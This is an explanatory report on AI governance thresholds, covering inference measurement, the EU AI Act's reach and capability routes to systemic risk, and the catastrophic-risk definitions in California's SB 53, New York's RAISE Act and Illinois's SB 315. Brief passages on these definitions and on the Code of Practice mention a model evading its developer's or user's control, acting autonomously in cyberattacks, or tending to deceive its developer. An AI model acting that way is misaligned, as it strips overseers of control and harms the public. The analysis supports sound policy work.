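Measuring inference can also understate how much people use a small model. Suppose a teenager gets 5,000 tokens of replies every night from a companion chatbot that runs on a model with 8 billion weights. A month of this takes about 2.4 × 10^15 operations, as much as 12 answers from the larger model. The teenager would add very little to the company's inference total, though China's count of monthly users would include them. A company could also lower its total without losing users by switching to a smaller or more efficient model, so lawmakers would have to keep revising the threshold.

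Total inference also differs from inference per task. The total measures how much work a model does across all its users, while a large amount of inference on one task can make the model more capable, for instance by letting it reason for longer or try many answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* illustrates this with a capability that would otherwise require 10^26 training operations but needs only 10^24 if the model uses more computation when it runs. A law aimed at dangerous capabilities would have to cover inference per task, because a few very intensive uses can add up to only a modest total.

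In the study, Samar Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI at the inference stage. These methods monitor what models do, verify what companies report, or enforce limits. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. This is encouraging for regulation of large cloud services, but a method can get this rating even if a regulator couldn't rely on the technology in its current form. Ansari based the ratings on documentation from four vendors. A second rater checked seven of the 20, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two.

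The study's readiness ratings apply only when the company running the model is cooperative and the user has low to medium capabilities. It finds none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Someone who can fine-tune a model can also remove its built-in limits, although controls on the surrounding platform may remain in place.

A regulator that relied on a company's inference figures would have much the same problem as one that relied on its user figures, because the company produces both. Checking individual requests would give better evidence but would intrude on users' privacy far more than checking a training run. Proposals to make cloud companies verify their customers' identities, as banks do, are also harder to apply to inference. A training run usually involves a large, identifiable customer and a long job, whereas inference involves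 huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software.

Ansari's ratings cover major commercial providers but not models run on people's own hardware, which Ansari treats as a gap in coverage. Measuring inference would therefore be an improvement for agents and business customers, whose requests pass through a provider's servers, but would do almost nothing for downloaded models. A threshold for downloaded models has to use something the developer knows before release, such as training compute or capability test results.

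## Does the EU AI Act regulate reach, capability or both?

The EU AI Act classifies models mainly by capability, using training compute as a proxy, and secondarily by number of users. Its heaviest model-level duties, which include assessing and mitigating systemic risks, apply to developers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A model with high enough capabilities belongs to this category automatically, but a less capable model with many users belongs to it only if the European Commission designates it. By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no designation based on reach.

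The classification applies to a model, not to the products that companies build on it. ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act concerned a search service, so it doesn't change how the AI Act treats the models behind ChatGPT.

### What the definition requires

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either "due to their reach" or due to actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model into the many products that depend on it.

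High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises whenever a developer releases a more capable model.

Read literally, the definition always requires a link to high capability, while reach is only one of two ways a risk can have a significant impact. A model that could help untrained people make a nerve agent might meet the definition with only a thousand users, because of the threat to public security. A mediocre chatbot with 50 million users probably would not meet it, because its risks are not specific to high capabilities.

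### Two routes into the category

The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the provision with amendments up to July 2026, sets out the two routes. Under the first, a model qualifies if benchmarks (standardized tests) or other technical tools show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

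Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the capability condition or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, the Commission's published answers to common questions say the developer could present evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. Safety measures generally don't help this argument, because a risk still exists after a company has reduced it to an acceptable level.

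A very capable model can bring its developer the full set of duties even if nobody outside the company uses it. A company that uses a general-purpose model only for internal work can avoid the model rules if the work isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect anyone's rights. But according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

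The second route is designation by the Commission, which can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts if the model has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those in the first route. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision. Five concern the model itself: its number of parameters, its training data, its training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its results on capability tests. The other two, points (f) and (g), concern business users and end users.

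A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can change the compute threshold and the Annex XIII criteria through secondary legislation, so it could add a user figure without reopening the Act.

The second route matters most for mid-sized models. As a guide, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Models between 10^23 and 10^25 are usually general-purpose but don't meet the compute presumption. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token of training data, so a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 7 × 10^23 operations, a fourteenth of the 10^25 threshold. Such a model is cheap enough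 to run that a company could offer it free to tens of millions of people.

The Commission might not learn how many people use a model trained with less than 10^25 operations. The developer doesn't have to notify the Commission unless the Commission has already designated the model, and the AI Act has no equivalent of the Digital Services Act's duty to publish user numbers every six months.

### Ten thousand business users

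The criterion in point (f) of Annex XIII is whether a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market due to its reach. The Act presumes a high impact once 10,000 or more registered business users based in the EU have access to the model. The criterion in point (g) is the number of registered end users, for which the Act sets no threshold.

The presumption in point (f) has a much weaker effect than the one based on compute. Crossing 10^25 operations classifies the model unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise. Reaching 10,000 business users settles only one criterion, and the Commission must still make an "overall assessment" of all the criteria (Recital 111).

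That may be just as well, because 10,000 is a low threshold. The EU has roughly 30 million businesses, so it amounts to about one in 3,000, compared with one in ten people for the Digital Services Act. The presumption also depends on availability and doesn't mention use. A cloud company that adds a model to its catalog arguably makes it available to all its business customers, including those that never try it.

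A freelancer and a bank each count as one business user. The presumption therefore applies to a model that 12,000 freelancers register to use for their invoices, but not to one that 200 companies build into apps with 20 million users. The Commission could take those 20 million people into account under point (g), but only if registering with an app makes someone a registered end user of the model it uses.

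### Can a model qualify on reach alone?

The recitals support both sides. Recital 110 states that systemic risks increase with "model capabilities and model reach", and its examples include discrimination and disinformation as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Recital 111 starts from the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", but concludes in the same sentence that a model should count as posing systemic risk if it has such capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The premise supports the capability criterion but gives no reason for the reach criterion.

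On a narrow reading, reach only increases a risk that high capability has already created. The Commission would then use the user figures in Annex XIII to help it decide about models close to the frontier, and a popular chatbot without high capability could never qualify. The definition in Article 3(65) favors this reading.

The broader reading relies on the word "or" in Article 51, which allows designation for equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. If impact always required frontier capabilities, the second alternative would add very little. The European Commission leans this way in its questions and answers on general-purpose models, which accept that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". (Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps.)

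The broader reading seems better for deciding which models the Commission may designate. But the extra duties that follow designation concern "systemic risks", and the definition of that term still requires a link to high-impact capabilities. Suppose the Commission designated a widely used, mediocre chatbot because its answers favored one political party. The developer could argue that any chatbot can have a political slant, so the slant isn't specific to advanced capabilities and the duty to mitigate systemic risks doesn't cover it. A court might reject that argument by citing the examples in Recital 110, but the wording of the definition would support the developer.

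### Counting the users of a model

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for using reach. This external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, proposes a way to measure reach so that the Commission can consider it alongside other criteria. Its views are not the Commission's official position.

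They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model by giving it an input and getting a response. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot and developers whose software sends requests to the model, but not people who read an AI-written article or whose email passes through an AI spam filter. Including indirect exposure would put nearly every internet user within reach of the major models, so the measure could no longer distinguish between those models. However, the definition omits people affected by someone else's use. If a recruiter asks a model to rank 5,000 applicants, only the recruiter is counted. Other parts of the AI Act cover hiring, but the same gap exists wherever one person uses a model on many others.

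The proposed count differs slightly according to how people get access:

- Companies that offer a chatbot or another user interface would report the registered users who send more than *N* requests to a particular model within a period *T*, such as a month.
- For people without accounts, they would count internet (IP) addresses instead. This is less accurate, because one person may use several addresses.
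- Companies that offer an API, a connection through which other software uses the model, would report the customers who make more than *N* requests.

Röttger and colleagues leave *N* open, but they would set it above one, to exclude people who try a model once, and low enough to include casual users. They prefer counting customers to counting API keys (the codes that identify a customer's software) because one customer can create many keys, and a key isn't tied to a particular model. Counting requests would also be misleading, since one customer can make millions.

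Annex XIII's count of business users can understate a model's reach, because a single API customer may itself serve millions of people. Under the proposed solution, every organization that makes a model available would report its own users, whether or not it developed the model, and the regulator would add up the figures for each model.

Suppose a developer's own chatbot has 3 million EU users, and 400 companies use the same model through its API. One of them runs a homework app with 1.5 million users. The developer would report 3,000,400 users and the app company 1.5 million, for a total of about 4.5 million. Under point (f) of Annex XIII, the same model might have only 400 business users, far too few to trigger the presumption.

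This method would count some people more than once, such as those who use the model through both the chatbot and the homework app. Röttger and colleagues expect the overall effect to be negligible, but they have no data on it. They are probably right about the 400 API customers, who barely affect the total, but the effect may not be negligible for a popular model that the same person uses in a browser, on a phone and in an office assistant.

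A model's user count also depends on what is treated as one model. The study's example is a single dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, whereas the European Commission treats all versions that a developer derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, which makes it harder to divide users among minor updates. A new pre-training run still resets the count to zero, even though a company could move 50 million existing users to the new model in a day.

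#### Why not use public data or surveys?

Röttger and colleagues reject public data, such as counts of downloads, searches and social media mentions, as a way to measure a model's use. Such data would spare companies the reporting, but it tracks popularity rather than how many people use a specific model in a specific month. Most of these measures can't isolate EU users or show when a model's use has fallen back below a threshold. Some don't work for models without public weights, and companies could easily inflate or manipulate others.

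Surveys wouldn't depend on companies' cooperation, but most people don't know which model they are using, let alone which version. The regulator would also have to question a large, representative sample across the EU every month or so, which would be expensive. Companies already have most of the necessary data, but the regulator would have to rely on their figures.

#### Two thresholds

The proposal needs one threshold for reporting and another for acting on the reports. The reporting threshold would apply to the number of users an organization has across all the general-purpose models it offers. Röttger and colleagues expect it to be in the thousands of users, which would require hundreds of organizations to report each month. They prefer user numbers to revenue or head count because a small company can serve many people.

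The trigger threshold would apply to one model's users across all those organizations. The study suggests that reach might become relevant only once a model affects "millions of users", which is well below the Digital Services Act's 45 million. Crossing the threshold would make reach a factor in the Commission's assessment but would not classify the model automatically.

A reporting threshold need not distort the total much. In the earlier example, if each of the other 399 API customers serves 900 people and the reporting threshold is 5,000, about 359,000 users would go unreported, roughly 7% of the true total. Undercounts this small should be typical if, as Röttger and colleagues expect, a few organizations serve most users.

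Nobody yet has the data to set either threshold precisely, so Röttger and colleagues propose starting the reporting several months before fixing them. The reporting threshold could then be adjusted to capture, say, 90% of all use.

The study leaves open whether the Commission could require these reports under the current Act. The European Commission states that the Act's provisions on general-purpose models regulate only the "provider", the company that develops a model or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. The homework app company in the example is not the model's provider, so routinely collecting its figures would probably require new legislation.

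### Slow harms and sudden catastrophes

Röttger and colleagues want to measure reach because chatbots influence what information people see and how they see it. A small bias may do little harm in one conversation, but across millions of users it could gradually change what a society believes. Their examples include a model that argues against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, one that reinforces gender stereotypes in stories, one that presents American customs as the norm, and one that misinforms people about climate change.

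These harms don't require an advanced model or a malicious user, since any reasonably capable chatbot can have biases and ordinary use spreads them. Capability risks, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, are more closely tied to deliberate misuse. The two kinds of risk also need different tests. An evaluator might check for political bias by comparing answers to thousands of everyday questions, but testing for dangerous biological knowledge requires specialists and difficult technical tasks.

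The study mainly compares the risks from reach and capability by severity and likelihood. Reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes", so its risks are probably less severe, but they are "almost certainly materialising right now" because people already use these models widely. Capability risks could be catastrophic, but experts don't agree on how likely they are or exactly how severe they would be.

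The claim about likelihood is an inference from the existence of biases and the number of users. This is a convincing reason to expect some effect, since it would be surprising if biased answers to millions of people had none, but the study doesn't measure how large the effect is. If people use several chatbots with different biases, some of the influence may cancel out, and a model's share of all use would then matter more than its number of users.

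The claim about severity holds for biases but less clearly for dependence on a single model. If thousands of companies relied on one model and it failed or had a security flaw, they could all be harmed on the same day. Recital 110 mentions chain reactions that could affect an entire city. Röttger and colleagues exclude models used in critical settings such as infrastructure, healthcare and finance from their analysis, so they don't rule out a catastrophe of this kind.

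They acknowledge that a reach criterion has drawbacks. More companies would have to do compliance work, including some whose models are far from the frontier, and the criterion could draw attention away from what some people consider the most critical risks. Rules on bias could also be politically contentious in places where people see bias as a social or political matter rather than a technical safety issue. The regulator would need expertise in social effects as well as security, which could strain its limited resources.

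The strain on the regulator is already a practical concern. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit of the Commission's AI Office had 36 staff when the office was about to gain its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Two months later, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Such a unit could process hundreds of reports of monthly user numbers fairly easily, but it would find it much harder to investigate whether a dozen more models had shifted public opinion.

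### How the Code of Practice treats reach

Even if the Commission designated a model for its reach, the benefit would depend on what the developer then had to do. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes these obligations in more detail than the Act. The Code is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as the default way for developers to demonstrate compliance. Only the Code's safety and security chapter is specific to models with systemic risk.

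Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft and found that reach played a minor part in it. The four risks it singled out all came from frontier capabilities, and its drafters had deliberately narrowed the list. It included risks to democratic processes and non-discrimination only as additional possibilities. Röttger and colleagues still concluded that most of the draft's duties could also address risks from reach. A developer's report on its model could include tests for bias, for example, although protecting the model's weights from theft would not reduce bias.

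The final version, the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), kept this basic arrangement. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Political or racial bias could fall under the last two.

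The chapter treats reach as something that can make a risk worse. Signatories must consider the number of business users and end users, including people who use the model through another company's product, as a possible source of systemic risk. But the chapter also treats a link to high-impact capabilities as an essential characteristic of a systemic risk, so it has the same problem as Article 3(65). A developer could conclude that its model's gender stereotypes also appear in much weaker models, and therefore leave these stereotypes out of its systemic risk assessment.

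Harmful manipulation is the specified risk closest to the concerns about reach, because it includes attempts to change the beliefs or behavior of large populations. But it mainly covers strategic influence, such as a campaign that uses a model to persuade voters. The gradual effects that worry Röttger and colleagues can occur without anyone intending them.

### No announced designation on reach

The AI Office has had little time to use its powers. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

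By early December 2026, the European Commission had not announced designating any model because of its reach. It also had not published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires, so outsiders could not check which models were in the category or why. When enforcement began, the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* described the category as covering "the most advanced" models that may pose systemic risks and did not single out widely used ones.

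Part of the explanation may be that there are few suitable candidates. The best-known chatbots run largely on their developers' leading models, which probably took more than 10^25 operations to train, so designating those models for their reach would add no duties. A designation would make the most difference for a small, cheap model behind a popular free app or companion service. To find such a model, the Commission would need user figures that the Act doesn't require anyone to send it.

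## How do US frontier laws define a catastrophe, and what does the definition do?

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, and all three set a minimum number of victims and amount of damage. The EU AI Act sets neither in its description of systemic risk. California's SB 53 came first and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In all three states, the definition mainly determines which dangers a developer must write about and report on, and it doesn't prohibit anyone from creating such a risk.

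### What counts as a catastrophic risk

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the full definition. The definition has several conditions, and a risk must meet all of them.

The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the statute defines neither word. If a company's own tests show that a model helps people with no laboratory training to grow a dangerous virus, the risk of a biological attack is foreseeable and, unless the help is trivial, material. A model that gives no such help in any test might still give a terrorist one missing idea, but that chance is probably too remote to be material.

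The developer's work with the model must also "materially contribute" to the harm. That work includes storing the model, so a company has to consider what thieves could do with badly protected weights. The model doesn't have to be the main cause. Suppose a group has the money and ingredients for a nerve agent but can't work out one stage of the synthesis. A model that supplies the missing stage contributes materially, while one that only translates the group's emails probably doesn't. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, an earlier version of New York's law set a stricter test for causation, requiring the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor". Without those requirements, a developer can't leave out a risk merely because a criminal would deserve most of the blame.

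A catastrophe must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Deaths and serious injuries seem to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. Casualties and property losses don't combine, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold. Property can be intangible, so the theft of $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency should qualify. A fall in the value of shares does not count, so if a cyberattack destroyed $200 million of equipment and cut the victim's market value by $5 billion, the total would be $200 million.

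All of the harm must arise from "a single incident". One release of a virus probably qualifies even if people fall ill in ten countries over several months. If a model ran a year-long scam that took $100,000 from each of 12,000 people, the losses would exceed $1 billion, but its developer could argue that these were 12,000 separate incidents. A July 2025 draft would have made that argument much harder because it covered a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

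#### The listed kinds of conduct

The list of what the model must be doing is probably the narrowest part of the definition. It has three entries:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
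- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A model can meet the first entry by helping a person, but it meets the second only by acting on its own. The list therefore covers an AI agent that breaks into a hospital network on its own initiative. It doesn't cover an attack by a gang that uses the same model to write its malware but chooses the targets and directs the attack itself, even if just as many patients die. The July draft would have covered the gang's attack because it included a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack.

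SB 53 refers to crimes such as murder, which usually requires a particular state of mind, but it doesn't explain how to apply that requirement to software. A hospital system that miscalculated doses and killed 60 patients would probably not qualify under the entry that refers to crimes, because a person who made the same mistake would be considered careless, not guilty of murder. The third entry requires no crime, so the same deaths could qualify if the system had caused them while evading its user's control.

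The official explanation of the list relies on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what earlier technology already made possible. A later analysis from September 2025, also titled California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), says that each entry describes something that used to require expert knowledge. A search engine can point someone to papers on deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine the papers and guide the person through making a pathogen. This is a good reason to include weapons but a poor one to exclude the gang, since the committee also cites writing malware as a skill that models have made easier to obtain.

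#### The exclusions

Marginal risk also explains the main exclusion, which covers information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion applies to a model that repeats a recipe from a chemistry handbook, but probably not to one that turns 30 scattered papers into a step-by-step protocol, because the form is new. A rival's chatbot that gives the same answer doesn't count as another source, since it runs on a foundation model too. It is less clear whether the rival's answer would count if somebody had posted it on a website.

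SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a US military cyberattack that complied with US law would not count. It has no equivalent exclusion for state or foreign governments. The last exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion seems to add little, because the definition already requires a material contribution.

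The definition that applies to whistleblowers is slightly wider and covers risks from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the 10^26 threshold. The law therefore protects an employee responsible for safety who reports a serious danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company's published plan doesn't have to cover that model.

### How the figures changed

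California's first attempt was SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed. The enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), used the term "critical harm" and set a figure of $500 million for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and for crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight. Either also qualified if it caused "mass casualties", which was the only test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The bill didn't specify how many casualties were "mass". It also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity, which SB 53 does not.

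| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Vetoed |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | More than 100 | At least $1 billion | Replaced before taking effect |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Replaced by later amendments |
| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | In force since 1 January 2026 |
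| RAISE Act, March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The $500 million figure goes back to early drafts of SB 1047. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it was part of the definition of a "hazardous capability", an ability to enable harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. By June 2024 the figure was part of a definition of harm instead. In that version, damage from cyberattacks could accumulate "over multiple related incidents", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The later change to "a single incident" may matter as much in practice as the increase from $500 million to $1 billion.

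When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people or at least $1 billion, according to News From The States. The text that takes effect in January lowers the first figure to "more than fifty people" (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026). Some summaries still give 100, including *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

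Neither SB 53's findings nor the September committee analysis's explanation of the definition gives a reason for choosing 50 people or $1 billion. The analysis lists more than a dozen ways legislators had weakened the bill to satisfy its opponents, but the list doesn't include the reduction from 100 people to 50, which broadened the definition. New York probably uses 50 because California does. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that New York's original bill lacked "adequate specificity", and the amendments addressed this by aligning the bill with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

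The thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion imply a value of $20 million per person, up from $10 million in the July draft. Both values are plausible, since US agencies often value a prevented death at somewhat more than $10 million when they weigh a rule's costs and benefits. But the thresholds probably didn't come from that kind of calculation, because the definition counts a serious injury the same as a death.

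The dollar figure will also become easier to reach because SB 53 has no provision to adjust it for inflation, whereas SB 1047 would have adjusted its figures every year. After ten years of 3% inflation, $1 billion would buy what about $740 million buys today.

### What the definition does before any harm

SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk" in several duties that apply even when nothing has gone wrong. The most important duty requires large developers to publish and follow a plan called a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, whether outsiders check its work, and how it protects unreleased weights. The company must review the framework every year and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days.

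The company must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It can publish them "before, or concurrently with" the release, so the public may learn about a risk on the day the model becomes available, with no waiting period for objections.

Some dangers arise before a model is released, while only the company's own staff are using it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that used an unreleased model to write its software for six months could send the state two summaries before the public knew the model existed. The summaries are confidential. The July draft would have required companies to publish the assessments, but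 legislators removed that requirement.

The definition also sets the scope of rules on public statements and retaliation against employees. A frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It also may not punish safety staff for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from such a risk.

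None of these duties limits how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. SB 1047 would have set a limit by prohibiting developers from releasing covered models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Under SB 53, a company could publish an assessment that found a material risk of a catastrophe and release the model the same day, provided its own framework allowed this. The July draft would have required the company to explain why it was releasing the model anyway, but the enacted law does not.

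The main weakness of this approach is that a vague framework is hard to violate. Gluck points out that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires specific tests, which leaves it unclear how much testing is enough. The Assembly committee describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and says companies must disclose "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to have these duties.

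Even so, disclosure can have some effect. A published framework lets outsiders compare companies, and a company that promises a test and skips it breaks the law. In discussing the required reports, the committee draws a comparison with the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. The comparison supports publishing what companies already know, but publishing doesn't help if a company has avoided finding out.

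### The same definition in New York and Illinois

Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would revise it, and signed the revised version on 27 March 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The definition and the ten framework topics are nearly identical in all three states, but the laws differ in how much detail a company must give and who checks it.

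| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Framework | How the company "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | How it "approaches" each topic |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
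| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes the words "in detail", which could give New York a stronger case against a company whose framework is mostly generalities. New York's regulator must also agree before a company changes the quarterly schedule for its internal-use summaries, whereas in California the company only has to tell the state. The New York regulator can also write rules to carry out the law. A company operating in both states may find it easiest to publish one framework that meets the stricter standard.

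The largest difference is that Illinois requires audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, but legislators dropped the requirement to meet opponents' objections.

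The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models. Under the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor may see the unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

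The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that ten biologists will test each model for two weeks before release. The auditor can find out if only four biologists tested it for three days. But the auditor doesn't have to decide whether two weeks of testing was enough, or whether the model was safe to release. The audit therefore makes developers more likely to keep their promises, but it doesn't make them promise more.

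Illinois's audit requirement may also influence federal law. All three states let a company meet certain duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois accepts one only if it includes audits at least as strict as the state's own.

### From a harm threshold to a test

Nobody can test a model directly for its ability to kill more than 50 people, so a developer has to convert the legal definition into something it can measure. SB 53 provides for this by requiring the developer's framework to describe thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". A developer usually does this in three steps. It first builds a risk model, an account of how a catastrophe could happen and how likely each stage is. It uses this to choose a capability threshold, the level of performance at which the danger becomes too high. It then decides which safeguards a model must have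 once it reaches that level.

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how the steps connect. Suppose 20 groups a year try to carry out a biological attack large enough to meet the definition, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. That gives 0.02 attacks a year, or one every 50 years. Now suppose half of the groups use a new AI model, which raises their chance of success to 0.5%. The expected number becomes:

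10 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.06 attacks a year

The model has added 0.04 attacks a year, or one every 25 years. If the company will accept no more than one additional attack per century (0.01 a year), the model is too dangerous to release without safeguards.

The same figures give a capability threshold. If ten groups use the model, the company stays within its limit only if the model at most doubles their chance of success, from 0.1% to 0.2%. The company can't test this with real weapons, so it might ask two groups of volunteers, one with the model and one without, to attempt a harmless task that requires similar skills. If the volunteers with the model succeed more than twice as often as those without it, the model has crossed the threshold.

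Safeguards then have to bring the risk back down. Filters that stopped three-quarters of the groups from getting useful help would leave an average of 2.5 groups with the higher chance of success. The model would then add 2.5 × 0.004 = 0.01 attacks a year, which is the company's limit.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue for starting with a risk threshold, such as the one additional attack per century in this example. Their own illustration is a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because a risk threshold specifies directly how much harm is too much. If a company's capability threshold allows a model to double a novice's success rate but not triple it, only a view about acceptable risk can justify drawing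 the line there. Risk thresholds also make it possible to compare otherwise unrelated dangers, such as a virus and an attack on a power grid.

They caution that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. The example depends heavily on the groups' original chance of success, which no one knows. If that chance were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, and the model still multiplied it by five, the model would add only 0.004 attacks a year and would need no safeguards. If it were 1%, the model would add 0.4 attacks a year, and the filters would have to stop 97.5% of the groups.

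Experience doesn't help much in estimating the risk of events this rare. Even if the risk stayed constant, four years without an attack would rule out only rates above about 0.75 attacks a year at 95% confidence, which is more than ten times the example's rate of 0.06. Aircraft engineers can support their estimates with records from millions of flights and tests of individual parts, but AI developers have a short record, models that change every few months, and opponents who adapt to whatever safeguards they find.

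That is why Koessler and colleagues would, for now, use risk estimates only to help choose capability thresholds. This is a sensible compromise, though a capability test can give a clear result while its pass mark still rests on a guess. The benefit is that outsiders can see and challenge that guess if the company publishes its risk model.

They also think that regulators should ultimately set risk thresholds, because companies should not decide how much danger the public must accept. The three states set only the severity and let each developer choose the acceptable likelihood. In the example, a company willing to accept one additional attack per decade could release the model with no filters, while one that accepted only one per century would have to stop three-quarters of the groups. Both could comply with SB 53, and an Illinois auditor could approve both.

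## If no catastrophe has happened, how does the law decide whom to regulate?

Laws on catastrophic risk have to apply before anyone is hurt, so they can't use deaths or damage to decide which companies to regulate. A legislature could in principle cover any model with a dangerous property, such as a strong tendency to deceive its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that this would be premature, because researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. A main purpose of regulation at this stage is to gather evidence that could settle those questions, and a law that applied only to models already known to be dangerous would exempt the companies whose reports might reveal the danger.

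Legislators therefore use a stand-in for danger that a company can calculate from its own records, such as training compute, revenue or spending.

### The two tests in state law

The three states covered in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois, all use the two tests in California's SB 53. A company is a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer if it also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. In California, a company that meets only the compute test must publish a high-level transparency report, according to the California Assembly analysis, but doesn't need a frontier AI framework.

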